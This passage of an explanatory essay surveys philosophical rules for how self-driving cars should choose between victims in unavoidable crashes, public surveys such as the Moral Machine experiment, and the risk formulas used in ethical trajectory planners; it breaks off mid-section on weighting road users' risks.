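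The distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't help when the car itself is about to run somebody over. A car that stays in its lane and hits the unhelmeted rider kills him, just as it would kill the helmeted rider by swerving. Foot saw her tram driver's choice in the same way, which is why she thought he should steer towards the one person. The distinction does help in Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist, because there the danger to the crowd comes from the motorcycle. The car may brake because ramming the motorcyclist would be killing him, while braking only lets the crowd die.

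Lawlor relies instead on the idea of a safe space. In his main example, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One of them judges the traffic correctly and runs to the middle, out of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. Swerving left seems much worse than swerving right, even though each would hit one person. Lawlor argues that this is because cars should not be on the pavement. He extends the same protection to anyone who is where they are entitled to be, including the first runner, a cyclist in a cycle lane and the car's passengers. If cars swerved to save the larger group, a careful person could be killed because of five other people's mistake.

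The rule looks worst when swerving carries only a small risk. Lawlor adds numbers to Nyholm and Smids's example of an oncoming truck. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each of its five passengers would have a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Staying in lane therefore leads to 1.8 expected deaths, 180 times the 0.01 expected from swerving. Lawlor still thinks the car should stay in its lane. He compares the case to that of a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1% chance of killing him. The surgeon may not do it, so Lawlor concludes that a 1% risk is far too large to impose on a bystander.

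The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who goes to a doctor for a check-up has not accepted even a small chance of an unwanted operation, while everyone who uses a street lives with small risks from other people's driving. Street users would also be safer on average if drivers swerved in cases like this one. An exception for very lopsided cases seems better than a rule that allows 180 times as many deaths.

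Lawlor's argument from predictability is more convincing. A rule that minimises deaths would lower the average person's risk, but it could raise the risk to a careful pedestrian, whose safety would depend on how recklessly the people around her behaved. If cars keep to their lanes, people can protect themselves by staying on pavements and using crossings, and they have more reason to do so. Lawlor suggests this might make the roads safer overall, but he has no data to show it.

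### Protect whoever would be worst off

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, bases his rule on the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what terms people would agree to if they did not know their own position in society. He argued that they would choose the terms that were best for the worst off, a rule called maximin. This fits Leben's view in *Ethics for Robots* that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures.

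The car would apply the rule in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each available action.
2. Find the lowest chance of survival that each action would give anyone.
3. Take the action for which this lowest chance is highest.
4. If two actions tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates them, choose at random.

In the motorcycle example, the lowest survival chance for anyone involved is 50% if the car hits the unhelmeted rider, 70% if it hits the helmeted rider and 90% if it hits the wall. The car therefore hits the wall. It does the same with four passengers, because each of them still has a 90% chance of surviving.

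Ignoring the number of people at risk can lead to more deaths, as Danaher's blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) shows. In its example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes and hits them, each has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. A car that follows maximin chooses the option that gives the worst-off person the better chance of survival, so it hits the pedestrians. The expected number of deaths is then about 3.8 instead of about 1.

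Leben replies that the result may seem less strange to someone who did not know which of the five people they would be. But such a person would have good reason to prefer swerving, because with an equal chance of being any of the five, their chance of survival is 79% if the car swerves and 24% if it brakes. The economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls in the same way in the 1970s. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that self-interested people would use maximin, and the rule has little support without that assumption. He also replies that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results when followed consistently. That may be true, but these results are unusually bad. Keeling also rejects the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

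Maximin also has the helmet problem. If there is no wall, the car hits the helmeted rider because she is more likely to survive. Leben answers that the incentive to go without protection would be weak, since such dilemmas are rare and a precaution helps in every other kind of crash. Anyone who wants to minimise total harm can say the same. This answers the worry about incentives well, but the helmeted rider could still complain that the car hit her because she had been careful.

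### Make those who created the danger bear it

Kauppinen argues that what the car should do depends on how the dangerous situation arose. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks Ricky should not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would risk one life instead of three. The students forced the choice on her by acting recklessly, so Sven should not bear the harm.

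The argument adapts Jeff McMahan's theory of self-defence. On that theory, people who voluntarily do something that foreseeably endangers others can become liable to harm, meaning they lose some of their right not to suffer it. Liability comes in degrees. McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is slightly liable because he chose to drive. If the pedestrian could deflect the car into a tree, but she would lose a finger and the driver would lose a leg, Kauppinen thinks she should do that instead of killing him.

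In the motorcycle example, the unhelmeted rider is liable because he ran a red light. His missing helmet is irrelevant, since it did nothing to create the danger. The passenger is slightly liable as well. Kauppinen holds that choosing to use a self-driving vehicle normally brings some liability, so by default the car should put its user at risk rather than an innocent outsider. The car should therefore hit the wall rather than the helmeted rider. The choice between the wall and the unhelmeted rider is less clear, because he is much more responsible for the danger but five times as likely to die.

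Critics may think that this makes the car punish people for traffic offences. Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Harris objects on similar grounds to any software that picks out people to die. Kauppinen replies that being liable to harm is different from deserving it. The students do not deserve to die, but they could not fairly complain if the risk they created fell on them instead of Sven.

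A more serious problem is that the car may be unable to identify who is responsible. Lawlor imagines a motorcyclist running a red light with a passenger on the back. The passenger has done nothing wrong, but the car cannot hit the motorcyclist without hitting the passenger too. A gust of wind might also have blown a pedestrian into the road. Kauppinen's theory excuses people who did not choose to take a risk, but it would be hard for software to recognise them. He accepts this and treats it as a reason to restrict self-driving cars in places where they mix with people. One would have to weigh that reason against the lives the cars save.

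This probably overestimates human drivers. Ricky infers the situation from the students' appearance and the time of year, but a real driver with a second to react would be unlikely to notice even how many students there were.

### Who is entitled to decide

Someone also has to choose among these rules, and it is not obvious that the manufacturer should. Jason Millar raised the question in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) with what he calls the tunnel problem. A self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

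Millar argues that the tunnel problem is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. Doctors leave such decisions to their patients: a patient with cancer may refuse chemotherapy, and a dying patient may refuse resuscitation. Millar thinks an engineer who settles the tunnel problem for every customer is being paternalistic in a way that doctors have learned to avoid. A very old passenger might always want to save the child, while another might never want to swerve. Millar accepts that cars cannot ask about everything and would reserve the choice for serious cases.

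The analogy fails because consent can justify letting people sacrifice themselves, but not somebody else. A patient who refuses treatment gives up only their own life, but a passenger who tells the car not to swerve also decides that the child will die.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes putting owner choice into practice with a dial. The passenger would turn it between altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, and the car would weigh lives accordingly. In the motorcycle example, the car would hit the helmeted rider if the passenger set the value of her own life at more than three times that of anyone else's. The dial would make the passenger's preference explicit and make her answerable for it.

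Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, reply that free choice would leave everyone worse off. They argue that it creates a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone is selfish. The motorcycle example can show how. Suppose that Anna and Ben each own a self-driving car and also ride a motorcycle with a helmet. Each is in their own car once when it has to choose between the wall and the other person, and on the motorcycle once when the roles are reversed. A harm-minimising car hits the wall, which gives its owner a 10% chance of dying. A selfish car hits the rider, who has a 30% chance of dying. Anna's overall chance of dying is then:

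| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car minimises harm | 10% | 37% |
| Anna's car is selfish | 0% | 30% |

Whatever Ben does, Anna is safer with a selfish car, and the same is true for Ben. But if both choose selfish cars, each has a 30% chance of dying, compared with 10% if both choose cars that minimise harm. Neither can fix this alone, so Gogoll and Müller want the state to require every car to minimise harm.

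The argument depends on people being sometimes inside the car and sometimes in front of it. That is true of most people, but someone who goes almost everywhere by car may be better off if all cars are set to protect their occupants first. The argument also supports having a common setting more strongly than it supports any particular one. Lawlor agrees with Gogoll and Müller that the choice should not be left to individuals, but he would make every car stay in its lane.

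A compromise would be to let passengers turn the dial only towards altruism, so that they could accept more risk for themselves but not push it onto others. This would keep the most convincing part of Millar's argument, but it would not work if children were in the back seat. Robotaxis are a different case, because letting the owner choose would mean letting the company choose.

### Leave it to chance

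The car could also choose at random. This avoids judging whose life is worth more, and it gives everyone a chance of escaping. Lin still finds it troubling, because a random choice ignores any good reasons there may be to prefer one outcome. If a car had to hit either one person or a bus queue of ten, tossing a coin would seem irresponsible. A few philosophers, most famously John Taurek in the 1970s, have defended tossing a coin even in that case, because each person loses only their own life and nobody suffers ten deaths.

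The meaning of an equal chance is also unclear. If the car in the motorcycle example picks each path a third of the time, the unhelmeted rider has a 17% chance of dying, the helmeted rider 10% and the passenger 3%. To give all three the same chance of dying, about 6.5%, the car would have to hit the wall 65% of the time, the helmeted rider 22% and the unhelmeted rider 13%. The car would then hit the helmeted rider more often than the unhelmeted one, so even a lottery can penalise riders for wearing a helmet.

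Randomness is easier to defend as a way to break ties, which is the only role that Leben gives it.

### What the car would have to know

The rules need very different information, and the car has perhaps a second in which to get it.

| Rule | What the car hits in the example | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | The wall, or the helmeted rider if there are four passengers | How many people are on each path and how likely each is to die |
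| Put the passengers first | Either rider | How dangerous each impact is for its own passengers |
| Stay in lane | The unhelmeted rider | Whether swerving would endanger anyone |
| Protect the worst off | The wall | Each person's chance of survival, sometimes to within a few percentage points |
| Make those who created the danger bear it | The unhelmeted rider or the wall | Who caused the danger, and whether they had an excuse |
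| Let the owner choose | Depends on the setting | The setting, and whatever information it requires |
| Choose at random | Any of the three | Which paths it can take, and the odds of death if the lottery is weighted |

A car can measure the position and speed of objects around it, and can usually tell a motorcycle from a wall. Seat sensors can count its own passengers, but it often cannot count the people in another vehicle. A good camera might detect a helmet, but that would not be enough to estimate a rider's chance of dying, because age can matter more. In the example, the unhelmeted rider is 1.7 times as likely to die as the helmeted one. If age affects motorcyclists as much as it affected the car drivers in Goodall's figures, a helmeted rider of 70 could be more likely to die than an unhelmeted rider of 20, and a car that considered only helmets would choose the wrong one to hit.

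Maximin is the most sensitive to such errors. Danaher thinks engineers could build Leben's system using survival figures from past crashes. But in his example, the car hits four pedestrians because their chance of survival is 5% and the passenger's is 1%. If the figures were swapped, it would hit the wall. No crash data could reliably separate 5% from 1% for particular people in a particular collision. Minimising total harm gives the same answer with either set of figures, because four deaths are much worse than one.

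A self-driving car can detect only some of the facts that determine fault. It could record that a motorcycle entered the junction on red, but not that the motorcycle's brakes had failed. The rules of staying in lane and putting the passengers first require the least information from the sensors, so engineers could adopt either one, perhaps without thinking of it as an ethical rule.

### Whether imagined crashes can settle anything

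Most objections to these rules describe a crash in which the rule gives an answer that seems wrong. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, argues that such reactions are poor evidence, and he points to the trolley problem to show why. Most people accept diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. After decades of work, philosophers have not agreed on a principle that explains the difference. Most people also find it permissible to drop the same man through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, though it is hard to see how the trapdoor could matter morally.

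Königs concludes that people's reactions to these cases probably depend on morally arbitrary factors. Because self-driving car crashes are so similar to these cases, he thinks people should distrust their reactions to the crashes too. He thinks they should instead reason from general principles, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that motorists should not shift their risks onto pedestrians and cyclists.

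One objection is that trolley cases mislead people because they are so artificial, and that more realistic crashes would produce better judgements. Königs answers that nobody has shown that the artificiality misleads people, that researchers would probably simplify the crashes again, and that realistic cases add risk and uncertainty, which people handle badly. Another objection is that people may have originally formed their general principles by thinking about cases.

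Lawlor defends the use of imagined cases by comparing them to laboratory experiments. An experimenter changes one variable and keeps the rest constant, and a philosopher can do the same with two imagined crashes. But an experiment is useful only if its measurements are reliable, and Königs objects that the intuitions people use to judge these cases are erratic.

If Königs is right, some objections lose more force than others. Lawlor's case for staying in lane under a 1% risk depends heavily on an intuition about a surgeon, while his argument from predictability hardly needs one. The complaint about helmets also keeps its force, because it follows from the general principle that people should not suffer for taking precautions. But general principles conflict too. Königs suggests that it is more acceptable to kill someone who has broken traffic rules, for instance by crossing on a red light.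 In the motorcycle example, this principle favours hitting the unhelmeted rider, while reducing expected deaths favours hitting the wall. Königs does not say how to rank the two principles.

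## Surveys and experiments on what people want the car to do

Königs thinks people's reactions to imagined crashes are poor evidence of what is right. Psychologists have collected millions of such reactions anyway, partly because people who dislike how a car chooses may refuse to ride in it or to allow it on their streets. These studies can show what people say they want, but none of them measures how often a car faces such a choice.

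### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys of a total of 1,928 U.S. residents. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and earned 25 cents each. In the typical scenario, a self-driving car must either run over a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

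In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

The next two surveys asked about participants' own cars. In one (259 people), some participants imagined riding with a family member. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the other (267 people), participants divided 100 points among different types of software. The type that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of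 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they might buy.

Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma is based on these preferences. They proposed a legal requirement as the solution, but the last two surveys suggest that people would resist it. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when software could save ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of considering a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

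Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could cause more deaths than it prevented, because it might delay the adoption of safer cars. Suppose, as a made-up example, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that the law would prevent another 20 in forced choices. A one-day delay in adoption would lead to about 27 deaths, more than the law would prevent in its first year. If forced choices were rarer, an even shorter delay would cancel out the benefit.

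This reasoning depends on people acting as they said they would in a survey in 2015, when hardly any of them could have ridden in a self-driving car. The researchers warn that the gap may not last. The gap also matters less for robotaxis, because passengers do not buy the car and may never ask whom its software would protect.

### Forty million decisions

The surveys varied only a few features of the crash at a time. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wanted to vary many at once. This required far more answers than a paid survey could collect, so they built a website that people would visit for fun. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could not avoid a fatal crash, for instance because its brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. Visitors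 clicked on the outcome they preferred.

The site launched in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine things:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
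- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a character's probability of being spared. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group over the older one about three times out of four. The other two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Visitors moderately favoured people crossing legally, and had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They also tended to spare women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people.

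Almost half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

Answers differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents there had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

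Some of the differences were related to national conditions. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people gave more weight to social status. These patterns suggest that visitors were not answering at random, but they also make it harder to justify using the answers as a rule, since few people would want a car to protect executives more carefully because a country's incomes were more unequal.

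### What the certainty leaves out

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who was in each group and who would die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. The assumptions limit how engineers could use the results. A real car might estimate a 60% chance that a figure is a child and a 20% chance that the child would die if hit. The experiment did not test whether people would still want to spare the child at the expense of an older person who was more likely to die.

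The results are also hard to use as the moral values in Keeling's formula for choosing under risk. Those values must reflect *how much* worse one death is than another, whereas the Moral Machine mainly recorded how often people preferred one outcome. Suppose the two groups at risk differ only in age. If every visitor slightly preferred to spare the young, the measured difference would be 1, the highest possible. If half the visitors cared enormously about age and the other half picked at random, the difference would be only 0.5. A car that used these numbers as moral values would give age more weight in the first case, where people cared less about it overall.

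The sample is also limited because visitors chose to take part. The researchers describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might adopt self-driving cars early, but pedestrians who never go online also share the road with those cars.

Forty million answers about unavoidable crashes are not evidence that such crashes happen. Awad and colleagues write that their frequency is "extremely hard to estimate", even for human drivers, because drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They argue that society should agree on how to resolve these dilemmas, however rare they are. That is a reason to study the question, but if the cases are very rare, that would still be a reason to spend less effort on it.

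### Choosing a position in the lane

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about a risk trade-off in ordinary driving rather than a certain crash. German respondents saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. The chance of a collision was very small, but any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance was lowest with the car in the middle, and moving towards one road user made a collision with that road user more likely.

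A car designed only to avoid collisions would therefore stay in the middle. Someone might want it to move, though, if the vehicle on the left held five people and the vehicle on the right held only one. As a made-up example, suppose that from the middle the chance of hitting each vehicle is one in a million, and that moving slightly right lowers the chance on the left to 0.7 in a million and raises the chance on the right to 1.5. The total chance of a crash would rise from 2 to 2.2 in a million, but expected deaths in the other two vehicles would fall from 6 to 5 per million encounters.

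On average, respondents moved the car a modest distance towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. The researchers estimated that with five people on one side and one on the other, respondents moved the car eight or nine steps further from the fuller vehicle than with one on each side. Respondents also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although they knew that a collision with either would be fatal.

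More surprisingly, respondents chose much the same positions when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly picked the middle position as the safest for themselves. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, just as someone might enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a fair chance of surviving. If so, the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found may be less serious in real traffic.

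The comparison is not quite fair, however. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive, and Bonnefon's participants were also willing to sacrifice themselves when asked about morality. They became selfish when asked what they would buy, a question Krügel and Uhl did not include in their German survey. The German researchers also invited a representative group, but the final sample is less representative because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people passed two questions that checked whether they had understood the task.

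Experts also seem to accept such trade-offs. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who work on self-driving cars, 12 in universities and six in industry, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The experts watched a video in which a self-driving car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

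The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car should be allowed to depart from a rule when following it strictly would undermine more important values. Patrick Lin's example of the branch blocking the road led to a similar conclusion. Because the study interviewed only 18 experts, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, it cannot establish how common a view is, but it can identify considerations that a planner designed only to avoid collisions would miss.

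People also care about what the car does after a collision, which became a practical matter in 2023 when a self-driving car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian it had hit. In an online survey of Americans in 2020 and 2021, more than 90% said that a self-driving car should stop at the scene, call the police and record the crash. The survey also asked whether a car should stay in its lane, with a 0.2% risk of killing five road workers, or change lanes, with a 1% risk of killing one. Expected deaths are the same either way, and 61% preferred changing lanes. Support for changing lanes was 72% among people told the car would detect only a collision with the single worker, and 48% among those told it would detect only a collision with the five. Detection could not save anyone in the scenario, so respondents apparently objected to a car that would hit someone and drive on.

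### Whether the format changes the answer

People's answers might depend on how researchers present a crash, because reading about one is very different from being in one. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues tested this at Osnabrück University in Germany in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). Participants chose which of two obstacles in the road to spare. In some trials they saw a realistic road from the driver's seat, and in others text on a grey background. Some participants wore a virtual reality headset and had about four seconds to decide, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit.

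The way the scenarios were presented made little difference to people's choices. Across two experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, people spared children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%. Participants in the second experiment valued elderly people more highly in a realistic scene, but this may be because some found it hard to tell elderly figures from younger adults.

When the second experiment allowed only 1.2 seconds for the realistic scenes and 1.6 for the text, choices became more random and age influenced them less. Sütfeld and colleagues cannot tell whether people misidentified the figures, pressed the wrong button or had no time to think. A road emergency is more like this condition than the slower ones, so human drivers probably do not act on the preferences they express in surveys.

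In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) showed 406 people eight pictures of a car that could continue towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers, and added a third answer, "no preference". Respondents chose to swerve 62.5% of the time, to continue 18.6%, and "no preference" 18.9%. They chose to swerve more often when this protected more people and when the pedestrians were crossing legally.

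The Moral Machine offered no third answer, so a visitor who thought that age should not matter still had to choose between a young person and an old one. This is a serious gap, because some people who decline to choose may do so on moral grounds. Germany's official ethics code, for example, forbids choosing victims by personal features such as age.

A limit of 15 seconds per picture had a much smaller effect than the third answer. By Tolmeijer and colleagues' counts, it raised the share of decisions to swerve from about 61% to 64%. Changing the picture's viewpoint between a passenger, a pedestrian and an observer made no significant difference. An earlier study in virtual reality had found that viewpoint did matter, and Tolmeijer and colleagues take the contrast as a reason to distrust surveys that use pictures. Sütfeld's direct comparison of formats is evidence against the format explaining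 the contrast, though it always put participants in the driver's position.

The agreement between formats may not extend to everyday driving. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to judge drivers in two minor incidents. In one, a parent is rushing a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. Different versions made the parent caring or abusive, had the parent stop or speed up, and ended with a safe arrival or a minor collision. About half of the ethicists read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. They rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10, with these average results:

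| What varied | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad character | 5.0 or 4.0 | 6.0 or 2.3 |
| Obeyed or broke the traffic rule | 3.8 or 5.2 | 4.9 or 3.3 |
| No collision or a collision | 5.5 or 3.5 | 4.2 or 4.1 |

The ethicists who read the stories judged drivers who broke the rule more favourably, while those who watched the videos judged them less favourably. A collision lowered the readers' ratings considerably but hardly changed the viewers' ratings. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor, and that the videos' vivid scenes of cruelty may have distracted viewers from the collision.

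In a second study, 146 students watched five such scenarios on a 360-degree screen. The driver's character again had the largest effect on the ratings, while obeying the rule and avoiding a collision each raised them by less than one point. The students and ethicists only watched, and the drivers they judged were human. It is unclear what the effect of character implies for self-driving cars, since a car cannot abuse a child. The researchers suggest that people may read a kind or aggressive character into the way a car accelerates, brakes and gives way at junctions, but they did not test this.

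### What the answers are good for

Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' agreement on a rule would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars. For example, they say that a government that gives children no special status, despite the public's preference for sparing them, should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not say that governments should obey public opinion.

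Krügel and Uhl, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, suggest that imposing a risk on people may be acceptable if there is a consensus behind it, and that training software on the judgements of a representative sample could be a way to build one. But the average of those judgements may not reflect a consensus. If half the population wanted cars to keep well away from cyclists and the other half did not care, the average would be a medium distance that few people had asked for. Cyclists could also reasonably object that most of the people who set the distance never ride a bicycle.

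In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris rejects the whole approach. He accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what the cars can decide and about the nature of morality and law. He finds it bizarre that the goal should be to discover public morality and program cars to match it. His basic objection is sound, since a majority can favour something terrible. But it applies less well to the 2018 paper, in which Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main guide to policy.

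In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) respond to the defence that the project was only meant to start a conversation. They say that members of the project also built an algorithm from the answers of 1.3 million people, and wrote that it could arguably "make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas". Harris's objection applies much better to that algorithm.

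Furey and Hill object that the Moral Machine shows only cases in which saving the most lives seems right. They offer others in which it does not, including the footbridge case and a version of the helmet problem with seat belts. Most people also think it is permissible to refuse to divert a trolley towards one's own children, even to save a larger number of strangers. Furey and Hill conclude that people do not believe a moral car would always save the most lives, and that there is therefore no conflict between the car people approve of and the car they would buy. They say that by suggesting otherwise, the project makes people wary of a technology that would save many lives.

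The evidence for Furey and Hill's argument is mixed. The Moral Machine tested one consideration they care about besides numbers, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and visitors favoured those who were. It did not include visitors' own relatives, but Bonnefon and colleagues included participants' relatives in their study. Those participants still called sacrificing the passengers moral but were unwilling to buy a car that would do it. Furey and Hill say this conflict does not exist.

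Their claim about public wariness is more plausible, though they give no data for it. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to use a self-driving car fell from 0.62 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the description moved from the car's technical abilities to its crashes. It rose to 0.68 after later descriptions presented the benefits and compared the cars with human drivers. This shows that attitudes are easy to shift, but the descriptions contained crash statistics, not trolley cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend asking people which behaviour they would find unacceptable, because people are unlikely to agree on the right answer.

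If people will not agree on what the car should do, the problem may be more political than moral. Himmelreich argues that trolley cases lead each person to look for the right answer, when a society whose members disagree needs a fair way to choose rules they can all accept. Keeling calls this the "wrong question" argument and rejects it. One reason to side with Keeling is that people can't negotiate a compromise until they know what they value and how much they would give up for it, and imagined crashes are one way to find out. A fair procedure can also produce a bad rule. If a majority voted for cars that swerved towards homeless people to spare executives, the vote would not make the rule acceptable, and explaining why would require a moral argument.

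## How driving software trades one person's risk against another's

Even if a society agreed on who should bear the danger in a crash, engineers would still have to turn that agreement into something a motion planner can calculate. A planner gives each possible path a penalty score and takes the path with the lowest, both on quiet streets and in emergencies. Almost all of these comparisons involve small chances of harm rather than a certain crash, so a car can make risk trade-offs all day without facing a forced choice.

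### From many paths to one

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner they built at the Technical University of Munich. It repeats four steps:

1. *Generate.* Starting from the car's current position and speed, the planner produces many possible paths, each with a speed at every point. For every path, it estimates the risk to each road user nearby, including the people in the car.
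2. *Sort.* It puts the paths into four levels of validity. Paths in the top level meet every requirement, including a limit on risk. The planner turns to a lower level only when the levels above it are empty.
3. *Score.* It gives each path in the best available level a cost, which normally combines risk, slow progress and discomfort.
4. *Drive.* The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

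The risk limit can rule out a manoeuvre. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The limit cannot be zero, because the car would then never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

In an emergency, there may be no paths in the top level. The planner then ignores progress and comfort and compares the remaining paths on risk alone. It has no separate program for crashes, so the same terms that influence how much room the car leaves a cyclist would also determine its path when a crash is unavoidable.

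### Putting a number on risk

The planner defines the risk to road user *i* on path *u* as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) × Hᵢ(u)

This product changes as the car moves along the path, and the planner uses its highest value.

The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The network produces a most likely route and a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around that route. A collision is more likely if the car's planned path runs through the dense part of the spread.

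Harm runs from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1. It depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's velocity. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which they come together, and the fraction assigns most of the change to the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle collide at 10 m/s (22 mph). The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. If the same car hits a 15-tonne lorry at that speed, the car's velocity changes by 9.1 m/s and the lorry's by 0.9 m/s.

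The planner then converts the change in velocity into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The researchers fitted its constants to the probability of serious injury in an NHTSA sample of US crashes. They made separate curves for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle hit.

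Geisslinger and colleagues left age and sex out of the harm score on ethical grounds. They also left out property damage and avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues gave a practical reason for keeping the score simple. A car does not know how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or whether they are wearing seat belts.

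Injuries that happen in different ways are also hard to compare. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) simulated a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m away, its impact speed is still √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) = 17.3 m/s, or 39 mph. They judged the danger to pedestrians by impact speed and the danger to occupants by how far the front of the car would crumple, then converted both measures into a common score. Somebody has to choose that conversion, and the choice partly determines whether the car hits the barrier or the pedestrians.

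### Two ways past a cyclist

A planner can combine the risks to different people by giving each a weight *w* and adding them up:

C(u) = w₁R₁(u) + w₂R₂(u) + …

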